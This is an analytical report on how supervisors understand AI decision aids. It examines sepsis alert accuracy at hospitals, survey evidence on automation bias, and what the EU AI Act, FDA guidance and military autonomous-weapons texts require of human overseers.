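At these settings, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. All four had adjusted the model to their own past patients, which may partly explain the difference. A nurse who changed jobs could misread a score despite recognising the software and the scale.

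Oregon and Emory have almost the same share of correct alerts, but for different reasons. Sepsis is more common among Oregon's patients, while an alert at Emory is stronger evidence of sepsis. Suppose a nurse examines a patient and estimates a 30% chance of sepsis. If these ratios apply to that patient, an alert should raise the estimate to about 68% in Oregon and 81% at Emory. Hospital staff who are told only the share of correct alerts therefore don't know how much an alert should change their estimate for a particular patient.

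The share of correct alerts also depends on whether one counts patients or individual alerts. The figures in the table are for each patient over a whole hospital visit, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed within 12 hours for only 3% to 5% of scores above the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* similarly reports that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis but only about 4% of individual alerts were correct.

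A missing alert can be misleading too. The software's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count result yet, so Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that first hour.

None of the interviewers compared staff beliefs about accuracy with measured figures like these. They could easily have done so by asking each nurse what share of alerts on their ward was correct and checking the answer.

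### Alerts that repeat the doctor's own suspicion

One doctor at Duke noticed that nurses called about an hour after every order for blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood, and concluded that the order weighed heavily in the Sepsis Watch score. The model updated every hour, so the timing fits, but Sandhu and colleagues do not report whether the doctor was correct.

If the alert was based partly on the doctor's own suspicion of an infection, treating it as independent evidence would count that suspicion twice. To avoid this, the doctor had to know something about the program's inputs, and had worked it out by noticing a pattern while using the program.

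The first version of Epic's software showed this problem more clearly because it used antibiotics as an input, and doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the software's success rate was 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The article describes these figures as the share of high-risk patients identified, but it also says that the model missed two-thirds of cases, so they probably show how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would achieve 50% on that measure.

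The second version depends much less on what doctors have already done. By the same kind of measure, its results ranged from 82% to 92% across the four health systems. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, the results were only slightly lower, at 80% to 90%. A doctor who had learned to discount the old alerts because they repeated what he already suspected would give the new ones too little weight if he kept discounting them in the same way.

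Some staff seem to have stopped paying attention to alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and cites alert fatigue and workload as causes. By contrast, Henry and colleagues cite a follow-up study at five hospitals in which clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. Staff may have paid more attention to TREWS because it was right more often, but the hospitals also introduced and supported the two systems differently.

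Field studies from 2025 and 2026 that record what the same people knew about both the case and the tool are hard to find in any sector. Wong and colleagues measured the software but not its users. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review, reports health workers' opinions without measuring the software. Staff complained of false alarms and opaque algorithms, and saw their experience and their contact with the patient as advantages over the software. They may well be right, but the review did not test their claims.

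### Familiarity with AI in nine countries

Surveys can reach far more people than a researcher could watch. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,016 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In an experiment within the survey, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

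The researchers measured reliance by these changes. They also asked participants how much they had heard about AI, whether they could program or had used AI applications, and two factual questions about AI. The table gives the estimated chance that a person would switch after advice from the AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
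| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI rely on it more than people with none, but reliance falls as background increases further. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On their account, beginners trust AI too much, and people with more background learn its limits.

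The evidence for the falling part of the curve is weaker than that for the rising part. The 16% for knowledge rests on only the 25 people who answered both factual questions correctly. The 16% for the combined index appears to describe no one in the survey, because the published coefficients imply an index of 1 and the highest value in the survey's summary statistics was 0.86. At 0.86 the same model gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with the least background. The fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, although three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. However, the simple averages peak at about 0.2, close to a typical participant's index, so the fall may be real, but its size is uncertain.

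A fall in switching also does not show that people relied on the AI more sensibly. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be correct, so the advice was presumably right about half the time, no better than chance. Participants who knew this would have ignored the advice, but the survey told them only whether the AI had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

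Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among them, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Background in AI may have made them more critical of the advice, or people with more background may have differed in other ways, such as looking at the pictures more carefully.

The researchers also used the practice rounds to measure skill. People who identified every practice aeroplane correctly switched answers after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The most skilled also paid more attention to what they were told about the AI. They switched about 20% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 16% when it was not, while unskilled participants switched about as often either way. People who know the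 task well may be better placed to use information about the machine, perhaps because they have their own answer to compare with the machine's.

But general familiarity with AI differs from system understanding. Someone can program and follow the news about AI without knowing how often this particular aid misidentifies aeroplanes. Most of the background questions also relied on self-reports, and people judge their own awareness poorly in other settings. For a hospital, the survey therefore suggests only that a general introduction to AI may make staff more willing to follow an alert without helping them tell whether it is right.

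### What supervisors ask to see

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists, all with experience of marking exams, supervised an AI system and were then asked what would have helped. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check the system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. They received the answers, the marks and a sample solution, but almost no information about the system.

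Most participants began by re-marking every exam answer themselves, and found that they could not finish. One participant thought it would have been easier to concentrate on supervising the system if they had known more about it. This makes sense, because the participants knew how to mark exams and could judge any single answer, but a person who doesn't know where a system tends to go wrong has little reason to check one answer before another.

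The groups then designed screens on paper. They wanted to see how confident the system was, how accurate it was, and which parts of an answer had decided the mark. One group also wanted to see the system's general marking policy. To help them review the cases, all four groups wanted to sort or group the answers to find the important ones, such as those of students just below the pass mark or answers with no marks or full marks. A mistake near the pass mark could make a student fail the exam. The groups chose the extreme marks because they expected the AI to do worse there, but nobody tested this guess about the system.

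One participant would have started with the answers about which the AI was least confident. A supervisor who did this would be using information about the system to find the cases that most need human judgement, but would reach the system's confident mistakes last, if at all.

Clinicians made somewhat different requests, which concerned the system's track record more than its reasoning. Several of the Duke doctors wanted to hear about patients whose sepsis the software had caught and they had missed. A doctor who used TREWS wanted to know which patients the developers had built and tested it on, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. The doctors could already examine their patients, so they may have felt less need to know the system's reasoning than the exam markers did.

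The workshops ended with paper designs, so they do not show whether the screens would help people catch more errors. People also may not use the features they ask for. TREWS could show which factors contributed most to a patient's score, but Henry and colleagues found that busy clinicians had little time to look.

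## What laws and official guidance require supervisors to understand

Whether supervisors get the screens, training and time that these clinicians and exam markers wanted depends partly on the law. The main texts are the European Union's AI Act, US guidance on medical software, and several military documents about autonomous weapons. They set out what lawmakers and officials demand, and from whom, but they are not evidence of whether any supervisor understands more as a result. Nobody can measure that yet for the EU's oversight rules, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

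### Five abilities in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include stand-alone software for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI inside regulated products. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. It does not apply to purely military systems.

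The consolidated text of July 2026, available online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system so that its supervisors are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things.

The first is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so that supervisors can detect faults and unexpected performance. This mostly requires understanding the system. A supervisor can notice some faults by looking only at the machine, such as a screen that has stopped updating. But if a warning system shows no banner for a patient who is obviously getting worse, only someone who has seen the patient will notice the failure.

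The second is to remain aware of automation bias. This means knowing one's own habits, which is different from understanding either the situation or the system. The Act specifically mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations" for people's decisions, so its drafters clearly had decision aids in mind. But awareness may not be enough. The doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained planted errors.

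The third is to interpret the output correctly. This too mainly requires understanding the system, since the same Epic sepsis score would trigger an alert in Oregon but not at Emory. Read strictly, it also requires understanding the case, because in the odds calculation the same banner meant different things for different patients. But the only aids the Act mentions are the tools and methods available for interpreting the system, so the drafters were probably thinking of the software, not the patient.

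The last two are powers. Supervisors must be able to decide "in any particular situation" to disregard or override the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The power to override comes closest to requiring knowledge of the case, because a good decision to override usually depends on it. But the Act requires only that supervisors be able to override, and a nurse who dismisses every alert out of habit is also using that power. The stop button matters less for a decision aid, which doesn't affect the patient until somebody acts on its output.

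None of the five abilities, then, ensures that the supervisor knows the case. A lawyer could argue that the Act implies this requirement, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and it gives the purpose of oversight as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A nurse who never sees the patient can hardly do either. This reading seems reasonable, but it would give the provider a duty that it cannot fulfil alone, since a software company that explains its model to the nurse still cannot give her time with the patient.

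Article 14 does require a check of the individual case for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Article 14 does not require them to use different evidence. If both compare the same blurred image with the same passport photograph, the second check adds less than it appears to, as may have happened with the successive approvals at Minab. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

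### What the deployer has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital could reasonably take competence to include clinical skill, in which case supervisors would also need to understand the patient.

But the nurse in the hypothetical ward who was covering for a colleague had competence, training and authority, and still had not seen the patient. The article would protect that patient only if a regulator or court read "support" to include enough staff for someone to go and look.

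Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Representative data are not necessarily recent, though one could argue that a blood pressure reading from the recovery room is no longer relevant five hours later. The duty falls on the hospital, not the nurse, which seems right because she cannot correct a colleague's late entry if she does not know about it. But the article does not require the hospital to tell her how old the reading is.

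Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. After an accident, these logs could show which alerts appeared and when, which is still unresolved for Minab, but they would not show what the supervisor had understood.

All of this was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The later date would apply to a hospital alert that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Those standards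 may settle some of what Article 14 leaves vague, such as what a provider must do to "enable" understanding.

### The American test of independent review

US law does not require clinicians to understand decision aids, but it excuses some developers from regulation if clinicians can check the software's advice. A 2016 statute removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies that exclusion. The FDA regulates decision-support software as a device unless it meets all four of the statute's criteria, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

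The first criterion excludes software that analyses medical images, so a tool that marks nodules on CT scans is a device however clear its explanations are. The fourth requires that the developer intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them in diagnosing or treating a patient (wording reproduced by the law firm Hooper Lundy).

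According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by using the software or its labelling to identify the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and to describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. A summary in the National Law Review also lists input quality, data sources and known limitations. These items cover much of system understanding. For example, a doctor who used TREWS wanted to know which patients the developers had tested it on, and a developer who followed this guidance would have to disclose that information.

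A general description does not explain a particular alert. A label that lists blood pressure among the inputs would not have told the nurse in the invented ward that tonight's banner came from an old reading. She would need this patient's reading and the time it was taken. The guidance partly addresses this need. According to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the software should also give the professional relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown, so that the professional can apply their own judgement. If a developer displays missing or late readings as unknowns, the nurse can discover the gap when it matters.

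The American test therefore concerns both kinds of understanding and connects them, because the professional is supposed to compare the basis of the advice with what they know of the patient. But it does not require anyone to examine the patient. Professionals can review the basis "independently" if they are able to judge it for themselves, even if they have no other evidence. For example, a doctor who finds in the chart the same blood pressure reading that the alert used has reviewed the basis without learning anything new.

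Reviewing the basis for a recommendation can also mislead people. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology doctors checked a chatbot's sources, which is close to the kind of review the statute describes. They often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the chatbot's wrong one.

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. One change extends the exemption to software that gives a single recommendation, whereas the earlier version expected a list of options. The experimental evidence does not clearly support the worry that this will encourage overreliance, even though a list seems to leave more of the choice to the doctor. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often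 when it came at the top of a ranked list than when GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA also now treats time as part of the fourth criterion. A professional making a time-critical decision may be unable to review the basis for the software's recommendation, however much of it the screen displays. Henry and colleagues likewise found that, in practice, busy clinicians rarely looked at the factors behind a score. The FDA did not define "time-critical", but an alert for sepsis or sudden deterioration probably qualifies. The FDA has to examine the software behind such alerts because it doubts that clinicians can review the basis for them in time.

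### Weapons and their surroundings

Military texts require more knowledge of the situation, because the law of war is largely about who and what an attack will hit. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified that protocol but accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions. This duty applies whether a person, a database or a program proposed the target, but it does not explicitly require attackers to understand the program.

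Texts about autonomous weapons also call for understanding the machine. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020) is a non-binding joint report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. It sorts human control into controls on the weapon, on the environment where it operates, and on how people interact with it. Users need to understand both the weapon and the environment. A weapon that fires at anything shaped like a warship has different effects on the open sea than beside a busy port, and nobody can foresee those effects from the manual alone.

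The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is binding on the department. To support understanding of the system, it requires training that teaches operators and commanders its capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions, and displays that show the system's status and that trained operators can readily understand. It also requires people who authorise or direct the use of such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, which depends on understanding the situation.

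A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An interim draft, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), would have required states to use realistic testing and training for operators and their commanders to ensure that people understood the weapons' capabilities and limitations and their likely effects in different circumstances. It would also have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. To follow a rule about effects, people must understand both the system and the situation, because a weapon's effects depend on what it does and on who is nearby.

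The group adopted a later version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "in different circumstances can be understood".

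Some details of the earlier drafts may have been dropped. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised a July draft for requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But Austria's delegate told the September meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Russia's delegate said that states should decide for themselves which forms of human control to use.

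The review conference in November did not turn these elements into law. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The convention works by consensus, and opposition from military powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A coalition of campaign groups counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

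### Software that proposes targets

The table compares the texts. The column on decision aids matters most for supervisors of the kind of software this report is about.

| Text | Understanding of the situation | Understanding of the system | Who must act | Decision aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not required, except to verify biometric matches | Capacities, limitations, faults and meaning of the output | Provider | Covered if high-risk |
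| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Possibly implied by "competence" and "support" | Training, with a separate duty on input data | Deployer | Covered if high-risk |
| FDA guidance | Information about the patient accompanies the advice | Inputs, methods, validation and limitations | Developer who wants the exemption | Covered, but software for images or urgent decisions cannot qualify |
| ICRC and SIPRI, 2020 | The environment of use | How the weapon behaves | States, as a recommendation | Weapons only |
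| Directive 3000.09 | Through the law of war | Capabilities, limitations and current status | US Department of Defense | Covered if part of a weapon system |
| UN elements, 2026 | Effects in different circumstances | Use of the weapon in different circumstances | States, not yet binding | Unclear |

Neither the EU Act nor Directive 3000.09 seems to cover software such as Maven, which helps officers choose targets but does not fire weapons. The Act excludes military systems. The directive governs weapon systems, including some that only point out targets to an operator, but probably not planning programs that are not part of a weapon. People who use such a program must still verify targets, but no text in the table clearly requires them to know how old the program's data are.

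The UN text may cover some programs whose suggestions a person must approve, although its definition appears to exclude them. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", and that the looser new wording depends on what the combination can do. In a network where one node finds a target, another checks it and a third fires, an analysis program might count as part of the weapon because it could supply data to one.

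If so, states might have to review such a program as they would a new weapon. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended, and the group's chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. States could settle the matter in the next two years of drafting. At present, the rules may not apply when an officer approves a program's suggestion, because a person is involved, even if the officer has almost no time to check it.

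### Who should bear the duty

Critics object that such rules leave supervisors to make up for problems that designers and institutions should fix. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and does not adequately address design and context as causes. Article 14 requires providers to enable people to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system, but this requirement does not oblige providers to redesign a display that encourages over-reliance.

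A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, adds that Article 14 does not address the problem, described by Endsley, that supervisors notice less as a system becomes more reliable. Article 14 does mention over-reliance, but as something supervisors should keep in mind however accurate the system is.

The Lion Air and air defence accidents give this criticism some support, because the KNKT and Ding traced the crews' gaps in understanding partly to design and procurement.

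Defenders of the Act can answer that it places these duties on providers and deployers, not on the supervisor. Article 14 binds the provider and begins with design, including the interface, while Article 26 binds the deployer. The Act also has separate requirements on risk management, data governance, transparency, accuracy and robustness. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, the text directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite those requirements. On this view, the supervisor is a last safeguard. The UN drafts likewise addressed states, calling on them to prevent automation bias as far as possible and not only to warn operators about it.

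That answers the legal point better than the practical one. A provider can meet a duty to "enable" awareness by adding a paragraph to the instructions, which costs far less than a new interface. If a patient then dies, the hospital can point out that the nurse was trained. The burden may therefore fall on the supervisor even though no article assigns it to them. The American exemption shifts the burden more openly, since a developer is exempt from device regulation because a clinician is supposed to be able to check the advice.

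Asking who can supply each piece of knowledge resolves much of the disagreement. Only the developer can say how the software was tested, and only the hospital can ensure that somebody enters readings on time. A nurse who has to find out either of these things is doing someone else's job. But no designer can know in advance that tonight's patient is grey and restless. Somebody has to look, and the most an institution can do is give that person the time and the authority to act. The EU Act is most specific about the knowledge a provider can supply and least specific about the knowledge that comes from observing the situation.

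Limiting where a machine may operate can also lighten the supervisor's burden. The ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be a lawful target that day and full of civilians the next, whereas a tank's military nature doesn't change. Under such a rule, an operator with outdated information is less likely to hit something civilian. Earlier UN drafts contained the restriction, but the July draft did not. The December draft would also have limited the duration, area and number of attacks, and barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a person's intervention. Similarly, a hospital could switch off an alert for surgical patients if pain sets it off too often, but it would then miss the cases the alert would have caught.

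A duty to understand is harder to enforce than a limit on use. An inspector can check whether a hospital keeps its logs or whether an alert is switched off on a surgical ward, but it is much less clear how to establish that a nurse is "aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* counts this among the Act's problems. A training certificate would be easy to collect, but it might not show that the nurse can apply the training. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator could recite facts about the automation that they failed to use. Freeze-probe questions about both the patient and the software, or a few planted errors in a training exercise, would be more informative, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require either.
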